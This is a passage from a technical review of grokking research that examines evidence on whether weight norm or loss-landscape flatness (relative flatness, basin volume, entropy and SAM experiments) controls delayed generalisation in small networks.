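The study is a preprint by four authors in Hanoi and covers small networks on small tasks. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* also identifies the norm as the controlling variable, but it shares the study's first author and so isn't independent confirmation. Two other groups have found partial support with simpler tests. Liu and colleagues nearly removed the delay by holding a transformer at 0.8 times its initial norm. In *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025), Lyle, Sokar and colleagues trained a transformer on modular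 addition and periodically rescaled its weights to their initial norm. It generalised quickly with every seed, whereas networks without rescaling needed strong weight decay to do so. Neither group measured how the delay grows above the critical norm, the main new result of the 2026 study.

### Does a larger norm just mean smaller steps?

Lyle and colleagues explain their result by the effective learning rate, the size of each update relative to the size of the weights. A step of fixed length turns a long vector through a smaller angle than a short one, so if only the direction of the weights affects the network's output, the network learns more slowly when its weights are larger. Adam's steps have roughly the same length whatever the size of the gradient, so its effective learning rate is η/‖w‖. On this view, weight decay speeds up grokking because it shrinks the weights, so each step changes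 their direction more.

The clamp experiment is strong evidence that smaller angular steps don't fully explain the delay. The norm was 1.5 times larger at the highest setting than at the lowest, so each step turned the weights through an angle about two-thirds as large. The delay grew 19-fold, rather than the 1.5-fold expected if it were inversely proportional to that angle.

The columns for higher learning rates allow a more direct check. A network held at 1.30 with a learning rate of 0.008 has an effective learning rate about five times that of a network held at 0.85 with a learning rate of 0.001, yet it took 16,893 steps to generalise, compared with 1,492. At a fixed norm, raising the learning rate eightfold shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. This comparison assumes that Adam's step length is proportional to the learning rate, but very small gradients can shorten the steps.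 Measuring how far the weights turned would make the test stronger.

The norm may instead affect the delay through the size of the network's outputs. The network multiplies three layers of weights together, so a 1.5-fold increase in the norm can increase the outputs by a factor of about 3.6. Kumar and colleagues changed the delay by rescaling the outputs alone. The clamp changed the norm and the outputs together, so it doesn't show which one controls the delay. Holding the norm fixed while dividing the outputs by a constant would separate the two effects.

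The size of the outputs may also explain why the clamped networks generalised at all. Rescaling cancels almost all of the effect of uniform weight decay, so during the clamp only the training loss could guide the direction of the weights. At a fixed norm, the rule can have a larger margin than a memorising solution, and then it also has a lower cross-entropy loss, so the training loss favours it. At a large norm, both solutions are almost perfectly confident on the training examples, and the difference between their losses becomes exponentially small. This fits the exponential delay, but Khanh and colleagues leave a derivation of that delay to future work, and Adam rescales the gradient, which makes the connection less direct.

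Lyle and colleagues' results are compatible with this. When they held the norm near its initial value, they also prevented the growth in outputs that normally accompanies memorisation. When they let the norm vary, the learning rate had a stronger effect than the weight decay setting, but a higher learning rate also makes decoupled weight decay shrink the weights faster.

### Networks with LayerNorm

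Many transformers use LayerNorm, an operation that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, so doubling the weights just before it has almost no effect on the output. The total weight norm is a poor guide to how such a network behaves, because much of the norm comes from weights whose size hardly matters.

Khanh and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, the total weight norm at generalisation varied by 15–17% across the fractions of data used for training. The norm of the final matrix, which comes after the last LayerNorm and sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3–5%. Holding any one group of weights at a larger norm delayed generalisation by a factor of two at most.

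Without LayerNorm, the total norm again had a large effect. Networks held at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 and 1.20 times the critical norm generalised after medians of 718, 6,608, 73,966 and 99,920 steps. The logarithm of the delay rose about twice as steeply with the norm as in the two-layer network. The effect is weaker with LayerNorm, which separates the size of the weights from the size of the outputs. This is further reason to suspect that the size of the outputs matters more than the norm itself.

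Fixing the norm can even prevent generalisation. When Lyle and colleagues added LayerNorm to their transformer and kept rescaling its weights to a fixed norm, it no longer generalised. They trace this to the attention layer, which sets how much each position in the input draws on the others. LayerNorm gave this layer much larger inputs, which made attention too concentrated on a few positions to train easily, and the fixed norm kept the weights from shrinking to compensate. When they applied weight decay to LayerNorm's scale parameters, the network generalised again.

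With that correction, they could choose when grokking started. They trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a learning rate too low for them to generalise, then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 changed the features and led to generalisation, but raising it to 0.001 did neither. The effective learning rate can therefore determine whether a normalised network learns new features, even though it explains little of the delay in the clamp experiment.

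### Which claims about the norm survive

A network can generalise late without its weight norm falling first. Kumar and colleagues showed this with networks that had no weight decay and no teacher, and whose norm rose. The modular-addition runs with an L1 penalty and Golechha's results on images and text support the same conclusion, as do the clamped networks, which generalised late while their norm stayed constant.

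Other findings refute a single fixed critical norm but are compatible with one that depends on the network and its training. The critical norm shifts with weight decay and with the scale of the outputs, and networks can generalise when held well above it. Researchers who sampled weight space directly have also found generalising solutions at high norms.

A suitable weight norm isn't enough to make a network generalise. Networks with the same norm can generalise at different times, and a network can reach the smallest possible norm without learning the rule. The evidence comes from Fan and colleagues' overlapping norm curves, Minegishi and colleagues' sparse subnetworks, and the sparse-recovery problems.

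These counterexamples are consistent with the weaker claim that weight norm affects how fast a network generalises. The clamp experiment is good evidence for that claim in small networks without LayerNorm, although the size of the outputs may be the more direct cause.

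## Does flatness cause generalisation? Tests from 2022 to 2026

Gradient noise can push the weights towards flatter solutions, but this only helps if those solutions generalise better. Flat solutions often have small weights too, so to test this, researchers had to measure or change flatness separately from the size of the weights. Several groups have done this since 2025 in networks that grok, and found that a network becomes flatter by some measures when it generalises, but sharper by others.

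### The flat-minimum hypothesis

The idea that flat solutions generalise is older than grokking. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed it in *Flat Minima* (1997), arguing that flat solutions are simpler. At a flat solution, small errors in the weights barely change the loss, so the weights can be stored with fewer digits. If each weight can be off by 0.1 instead of 0.001, it needs two fewer decimal digits, which saves about 1.5 million bits in a network with 227,000 weights. A network with a shorter description is simpler, and simple rules are more likely to hold for new data.

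Keskar and colleagues (2017) found in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that networks trained on large batches ended at sharper solutions and did worse on new data than networks trained on small batches. Power and colleagues found that flatness correlated with generalisation in their permutation experiments, so they suggested that grokking may happen only after the weights reach a flatter region. But a correlation across finished networks doesn't show whether flatness came first, or whether something else, such as a small weight norm, produced both.

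*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) raised the main objection, which is that rescaling the weights can change a network's sharpness without changing its outputs. In the w₁w₂x model, for example, (4, ¼) is eight times as sharp as (1, 1), and ReLU networks allow the same rescaling between layers. Anyone can therefore make a generalising network as sharp as they like. A useful test of the hypothesis needs a sharpness measure that rescaling doesn't affect.

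### Relative flatness

Petzka and colleagues (2021) proposed a measure of this kind in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, and Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, applied it to grokking. It covers a single layer with weight matrix W, which receives features φ(x) from the layers before it:

κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_s′⟩ Tr(H_s,s′).

The sum runs over all pairs of rows of W, and H_s,s′ is the part of the Hessian for rows s and s′. Roughly, κ is the curvature in that layer multiplied by the squared size of its weights. Despite the name, a small κ means a flat solution. If w₂ is the layer in the model w₁w₂x, the curvature along w₂ is 2w₁², so κ = 2w₁²w₂², which equals 2 at every point of the zero-loss curve.

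For the last layer of a classifier trained with cross-entropy, Han and colleagues used a simpler expression that is an upper bound on κ at a minimum:

‖W‖² ‖φ‖² (1 − Σ p_c²),

averaged over the training examples. Here p_c is the probability that the network gives to answer c. The last factor is zero when the network is certain and close to 1 when it spreads its probability over many answers.

Two-layer transformers were trained for a million steps on half of a modular arithmetic table, using AdamW and a weight decay of 1. Relative flatness, a measure on which higher values mean a sharper solution, stayed high while the networks memorised. It fell steeply only when validation accuracy began to rise.

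The team compared this with neural collapse, in which the features of all examples with the same answer gather around one point. Collapse began earlier, during memorisation. In a separate experiment on CIFAR-10, preventing the features from gathering did not reduce accuracy. They concluded that relative flatness is more closely tied to generalisation than neural collapse is.

The timing fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit if learning the rule caused the flatness. When an efficient circuit for the rule replaces memorisation, the weights can shrink as the uncertainty falls, and both changes lower κ.

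### Training networks to be sharp

Han and colleagues therefore changed flatness directly. They trained networks on the usual loss minus λκ, where λ now sets how strongly training rewards sharpness. All the networks still fitted their training data almost perfectly, but they did worse on new data.

| Task | Network | Validation accuracy, ordinary training | With the reward for sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
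| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 | 78% | 60% |
| ImageNet-100 (photographs) | Vision transformer | 42% | 38% |
| SST-5 (sentiment of sentences) | TinyBERT | 44% | 38% |
| SST-5 | DistilGPT2 | 45% | 37% |

When the team removed the reward partway through training, accuracy rose to about the ordinary level and the networks became flatter, with κ falling from 2,210 to 1.9 on CIFAR-10. They compare this delayed improvement to grokking and suggest that relative flatness may be necessary for generalisation.

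The recovery is hard to interpret because they changed several other settings when they removed the reward. On CIFAR-10 they raised the learning rate tenfold, switched to a schedule that gradually lowers it, and introduced weight decay. Any of these changes could have contributed to the improvement.

Their additional runs are also evidence that flatness is not strictly necessary for generalisation, because the networks generalised nearly as well as ordinary ones without becoming flat. With a reward one-tenth as strong, κ stayed high but accuracy was only slightly below 78%. With a tighter limit on the last layer's weights, the network was still sharp and reached about 75%.

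Because κ is close to zero when the network is certain, the reward also encourages uncertain answers, which works against the ordinary loss. Han and colleagues note this conflict, and had to limit the last layer's weights to keep training stable. Lower accuracy could come from this conflict as well as from sharpness. The networks also classified many new images correctly before the late improvement, whereas guessing on CIFAR-10 would score only 10%. The team leaves open how closely these delays resemble ordinary grokking, and accepts that encouraging flatter solutions does not improve generalisation much.

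### Volume shrinks during grokking

The Hessian describes the loss only very close to a solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, instead estimated the volume of the surrounding basin, the region where the training loss stays below a threshold. For each network, they moved from the trained weights in 500 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss crossed the threshold in each direction. The volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ over all directions, where n is the number of weights.

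The average depends almost entirely on the longest distances. With 100,000 weights, a direction that is 1% longer than another contributes about 10⁴³² times as much. The method also misses any part of the basin that a straight line from the centre can't reach. The estimates are therefore useful for comparing networks but not as absolute volumes. The main comparisons gave the same results with 50 directions and with lower thresholds.

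Rescaling affects a basin's volume less than its Hessian eigenvalues. For the model w₁w₂x, Fan, Sandlund and Ko calculated the area of the basin exactly and found that it is the same at every point of the zero-loss curve. Moving from (1, 1) to (4, ¼) stretches the basin fourfold in one direction and squeezes it fourfold in the other, so the area doesn't change. When the two layers of a larger network have different numbers of weights, the stretching and squeezing no longer cancel. To correct for this, the team made the random steps in each layer proportional to the size of that layer's weights.

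They applied the method to a network with one hidden layer that learned modular arithmetic with modulus 97 from about 33% of the table. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, the training loss barely changed while test accuracy rose sharply. The volume shrank steadily, starting before test accuracy began to rise. The same happened with 30% and 31% of the table. The volume changed very little for an MNIST network trained for much longer than usual, so long training alone doesn't explain the decline.

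By this measure, a network moves from a flat solution to a sharp one when it groks, the opposite of what Han and colleagues found. This result also counts against Millidge's argument that a random walk finds generalising solutions because their regions are larger. Fan, Sandlund and Ko think steady progress fits the evidence better than a random walk.

The final solution appears to be sharp but still simple. Compression experiments in *The complexity dynamics of grokking* (DeMoss et al., 2025) indicate that a network's complexity falls during grokking. A short rule may need precise weights, so a simple solution doesn't have to be flat. This breaks the link between flatness and simplicity that the 1997 argument relies on.

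The team found a similar result with images when they compared training sets of different sizes. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, but its basin, the region around its weights that fits those 60 images, is much smaller than that of a network trained on the 60 alone. The network trained on all the images is therefore sharper, yet it generalises far better. Networks trained on additional images with wrong labels also had small basins but generalised badly, so sharpness does not guarantee good generalisation.

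When only the optimiser or batch size changed and the training set stayed the same, larger basins tended to go with better accuracy, as Keskar and colleagues had found. Flatness can therefore help compare training methods on one dataset without explaining why more data helps. Grokking is an exception even to this limited rule, because the network becomes both sharper and more accurate while the training set stays the same.

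### Counting all the solutions

Generalising solutions could each have a small basin and still fill most of weight space, if there are enough of them. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) examines their total volume by treating the network as a physical system whose energy is the training loss. The system's entropy at a given training loss and test accuracy is the logarithm of the volume of all weight settings that produce both.

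*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by an overlapping team, summarises the results. Generalising solutions occupied a much larger volume than memorising ones. No entropy barrier (a bottleneck with few available weight settings) or energy barrier (a stretch where the training loss has to rise) separated the two. Even so, networks trained with AdamW spent a long time among the less numerous memorising solutions.

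Zhang and colleagues compare late generalisation to the formation of glass. When a liquid cools too quickly, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement and then move very slowly towards a more stable one. They propose that training lowers the loss so fast that the network gets stuck in a similar way. On this account, the delay comes from slow movement, not a scarcity of generalising solutions.

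This would explain why Millidge's random walk stays among generalising solutions, although he assumed that memorising ones fill most of the zero-loss set. Which assumption is right may depend on the amount of data, because every training example rules out some memorising solutions. The follow-up uses the original setup, training a one-layer transformer to compute (x² + y) modulo 67 and holding out 30% of the examples. The usual testbed holds out 70%, which allows many more memorising solutions. Comparing the volumes of the two kinds of solution also requires a limit on the size of the weights, since either volume can otherwise be infinite.

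Zhang and colleagues also built an optimiser, WanD, from a sampling method that steers a system away from energy levels it has already visited often. WanD eliminated the delay without any constraint on the weights, and the generalising solutions it found had large norms. The researchers present these solutions as counterexamples to the claim that grokking comes only from the norm falling into the Goldilocks zone. But such solutions may be difficult to reach with AdamW, so the result doesn't show that the norm is unimportant in ordinary training.

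Ordinary training may still meet a barrier when an entropy calculation shows none, because the calculation averages over all weight settings with the same loss and accuracy and can miss an obstacle on one particular path. *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens* (2023) describes a region of bad solutions between memorisation and generalisation, which SGD crosses slowly when there is little data. It also reports that the Hessian has a large condition number, the ratio of its largest curvature to its smallest. This slows gradient descent because the steepest direction limits the step size, so the flattest direction needs many steps.

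Kozyrev had already proposed a similar explanation based on entropy, in which noise moves the weights from narrow ravines in the zero-loss set to a wide valley. If the path to generalising is about as long as the path to fitting the data, a random walk should need the square of the number of steps that fitting took. This matches the most famous run, which took about 1,000 steps to fit the data and 1,000,000 to generalise. It does not match Nanda and colleagues' main run, which took about 1,400 steps to memorise the data and generalised after roughly 10,000, far fewer than the predicted 2 million.

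### Do the weights wander?

Chan and colleagues looked for glass-like behaviour in how the weights moved. They averaged 20 runs of 10,000 steps on the modulo-67 task, with full-batch training and a tiny amount of added noise. The distance the weights moved in 20 steps fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 steps, and to about 0.0001 by the end.

They also estimated the fractal dimension of the path, which compares its length with the distance between its ends. The dimension is 1 for a straight line and 2 for a random walk. It fell to about 1 once the networks had fitted the training data and began to rise only after they had generalised. The weights were therefore moving in nearly the same direction during the delay, which fits a steady drift much better than a random search. The evidence is limited because each measurement covers only 20 steps, and any smooth path looks straight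 over a short enough distance.

To free the weights, the team borrowed a technique from simulations of glass, in which researchers swap particles to help the material settle. Whenever the fractal dimension dropped below 1.1, they exchanged the values of randomly chosen weights within each layer. Swapping about 1% of the weights worked best and shortened the delay substantially. Adding large random noise to the weights had a similar effect. (The team calls its method SAM-Swap, but it has nothing to do with sharpness-aware minimisation.)

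Swapping two weights does not change the norm, so the swaps did not work by shrinking the weights directly. Chan and colleagues credit random exploration of weight space. But the swaps also damage the memorised solution, which raises the training loss and restores a gradient, so the network may generalise sooner because it has to relearn part of the task. Testing noise that moves the weights only along the zero-loss set would help to separate the two explanations.

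### Training for flatness without weight decay

If flat solutions generalise, an optimiser that seeks them should produce grokking. Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, a method that Foret and colleagues introduced in 2021. SAM tries to lower the highest loss within a distance ρ of the current weights:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), with ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

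At each step it moves a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This takes two gradient computations per step instead of one.

Harwani trained one- and two-layer transformers on addition modulo 97 and 113, using full-batch updates on 30% of the pairs. Each combination of depth and modulus had five random seeds. The SAM runs used nine values of ρ, from 0.01 to 1.25.

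| Training | Runs | Share that generalised |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM or weight decay | 20 | 0% |
| SAM only | 180 | 0% |
| Weight decay, with or without SAM | 200 | 99% |

A run counted as generalised once training and validation accuracy both exceeded 99%. The networks trained only with SAM had by far the lowest Hessian eigenvalues, yet none generalised at any ρ. Weight decay alone produced grokking in 19 of 20 runs. These experiments are strong evidence that a low Hessian eigenvalue is not enough to make a network generalise.

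However, the failed networks' average validation accuracy was between 26% and 45%, while guessing would score about 1%. A network that had learned only that a + b equals b + a would score about 30% if the training set were a random 30% of ordered pairs, because it would know the answer whenever it had seen the pair in reverse. But Harwani describes splitting unordered pairs into training and validation sets, which would prevent this, so the reason for the partial success is unclear.

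When Harwani added SAM to weight decay, the networks usually generalised in fewer steps. The largest speedup was in the one-layer network at modulus 97, where the average fell from 11,169 steps to 2,798 at ρ = 1. In the two-layer networks, the largest speedups were about 2.0-fold at modulus 113 and 1.6-fold at modulus 97. SAM does twice as many gradient computations per step, so measured by total computation, the one-layer speedup was about twofold and the two-layer networks gained nothing.

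SAM combined with weight decay also sped up generalisation on image and text tasks, including Omnigrok's versions of MNIST and IMDb. Harwani accepts that these tasks can't isolate the cause, because the networks already generalise under ordinary training. The IMDb accuracy threshold was also only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Harwani attributes the faster grokking to flatness, but the measurements for one-layer networks don't fit this well. At modulus 113, SAM with ρ = 0.5 nearly tripled the speed of generalisation, but the final networks were sharper, with an average largest eigenvalue of 1.3, compared with 0.055 for weight decay alone. In the two-layer networks, adding SAM lowered the eigenvalues. These figures describe the end of training, and the networks may have been flatter when they generalised. Measurements during the transition would show whether flatness accompanies the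 speed-up.

The tables also complicate Harwani's claim that weight norm separates the two kinds of solution. They list the largest eigenvalue both on its own and divided by the squared norm, so comparing the averages gives a rough estimate of the norm. At modulus 113, the estimate for the one-layer networks is about 66 with weight decay and 68 without it, while for the two-layer networks it is about 27 with weight decay and 81 without it. Each estimate comes from only three networks and gives more weight to the sharper ones, but the one-layer estimates suggest that a generalising network can end with nearly the same norm as a memorising one.

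### Two solutions with equal curvature

Harwani constructed a memorising and a generalising solution for the same small network to explain why flatness alone fails. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of the first two. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units and must fit n training examples under a squared-error loss.

The memorising solution uses one hidden unit per training example. The unit for example x_i, with answer y_i, has input weights r·x_i, bias −r(d − 1) and output weight y_i/r, where r is a positive number that sets the scale. On its own example, the unit receives rd − r(d − 1) = r and contributes the correct answer. Any other input differs in at least one entry, so the unit receives −r or less and the ReLU returns zero. The network therefore fits every training example and outputs zero for all other inputs.

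The generalising solution needs only four hidden units, one for each combination of the first two entries. Each unit ignores the remaining entries and responds only to its own combination. (Harwani also allows versions that check more entries than necessary.)

In both solutions, every training example activates exactly one hidden unit. The gradient of the network's output on that example has the same length in both cases, and the trace of the Hessian is

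r² + (d + 1)/r².

The traces are equal, but the memorising solution needs a new unit for each example, so its norm grows with the training set. With d = 10, r = 1 and 100 examples, both traces are 12, but the memorising solution has norm 96 and the generalising one has norm 4. Weight decay therefore penalises the memorising solution more, whereas a penalty on the trace would be the same for both.

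The result changes if we measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue, as Harwani does in the experiments. We calculated the eigenvalues directly from these weights. In the memorising solution, each example depends on its own set of weights, so the curvature is spread evenly over 100 directions, each with eigenvalue 0.12. In the generalising solution, about 25 examples share each unit, so changing a unit affects all of them together and the loss is more sensitive to its weights. The largest eigenvalue is at least 1, which makes the generalising solution at least eight times as sharp by this measure.

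Harwani also uses the construction to explain why SAM speeds up grokking. Gradient descent is unstable near a solution whose curvature a exceeds 2/η. Under an approximation that Harwani adopts, SAM behaves as if the curvature were a(1 + γa), where γ grows with ρ, so it becomes unstable at a lower curvature. Weight decay can raise the memorising solution's curvature to that level. In the example above, reducing r from 1 to 0.32 lowers the solution's norm from 96 to 44 and raises its curvature from 0.12 to 1.08. With η = 1 and γ = 1, the limit is 2, so gradient descent would stay at the memorising solution throughout, but SAM would leave because its effective curvature rises from 0.13 to 2.23.

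This doesn't explain why SAM should end at the generalising solution, because the theorem covers only the stability of the memorising solution. In this example, the generalising solution has a larger top eigenvalue at the same r, so SAM would leave it even sooner. It could be stable at another r, but the theorem doesn't show that training would reach it.

### Why the measurements disagree

Two measures of sharpness gave opposite results in Harwani's experiments. In one-layer networks at modulus 113, the largest eigenvalue averaged 0.055 with weight decay and 0.002 without regularisation, so the generalising networks were sharper by this measure. Relative flatness averaged 9 with weight decay and 48 without regularisation, so by this second measure they were flatter. The same conflict appeared at modulus 97. The spread between networks was about as large as these averages, so the exact figures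 are unreliable.

Part of the conflict comes from the confidence of the networks. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and gives the correct one the probability

p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

where z is the gap between the two scores. Let z equal a single weight w. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ʷ), and its curvature is p(1 − p). At w = 2, p is 0.88 and the curvature is 0.105. At w = 10, p is 0.99995 and the curvature is 0.000045. The model chooses the same answer in both cases, but the curvature is about 2,300 times smaller simply because the output is larger.

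Networks trained without weight decay can keep increasing their outputs after memorising the data. This makes them very flat, as measured by the largest Hessian eigenvalue, even though they haven't learned the rule. Weight decay limits the outputs, which leaves more curvature in the loss. A generalising network can therefore look sharper than a memorising one for reasons unrelated to how well it generalises.

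Relative flatness multiplies the curvature by the squared weight, which reduces the effect of confidence without removing it. In the example, relative flatness falls from 0.42 at w = 2 to 0.0045 at w = 10, a factor of 93. Harwani makes the same criticism of the measure. In a real network, weight decay shrinks the last layer and its features, which lowers relative flatness. It also makes the network's answers less certain, which raises relative flatness. Either effect can be larger.

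The measures also cover different parts of the network. Relative flatness, as Han and colleagues use it, depends only on the last layer. The largest eigenvalue covers all the weights but describes only the steepest direction, while basin volume depends mostly on the widest directions. A solution can be steep in one direction and wide in many others, so these measures can give conflicting results even when all are accurate.

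| Measure | What it describes | Result in grokking experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Relative flatness | Curvature in the last layer, scaled by its weights | Flatter when the network generalises |
| Basin volume | Space around one solution, up to a fixed loss | Smaller when the network generalises |
| Entropy | Total volume of all solutions of one kind | Larger for generalising solutions |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Steepest direction over all weights | Higher in generalising networks than in unregularised ones |

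Confidence can also affect basin volume. In the two-answer model, a loss threshold of 0.1 corresponds to w ≈ 2.25. The weight can shrink by 44% from w = 4 before the loss reaches the threshold, and by 77% from w = 10. Confidence is a less likely explanation for the shrinking volume in Fan, Sandlund and Ko's grokking runs, because their training loss barely changed.

In the two-layer transformers, Harwani found that networks trained with weight decay were sharper than those trained without it, by both relative flatness and the largest eigenvalue. At modulus 113, the largest eigenvalue averaged 59,100 with weight decay and 7 without. Nine of the ten networks trained with weight decay alone had passed 99% validation accuracy, but average validation accuracy at the end of training was only 88% and 82% at the two moduli. Some networks had evidently lost accuracy after generalising, so the extreme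 sharpness may reflect a late instability rather than the generalising solution.

Confidence also limits what the SAM-only runs can show. SAM can lower the worst loss near the current weights by finding a wider basin or by making the network more confident on its training examples. Harwani's experiments rule out the simple claim that low curvature is enough for generalisation, but testing whether the shape of the basin matters would require comparing memorising and generalising networks whose outputs have the same scale.
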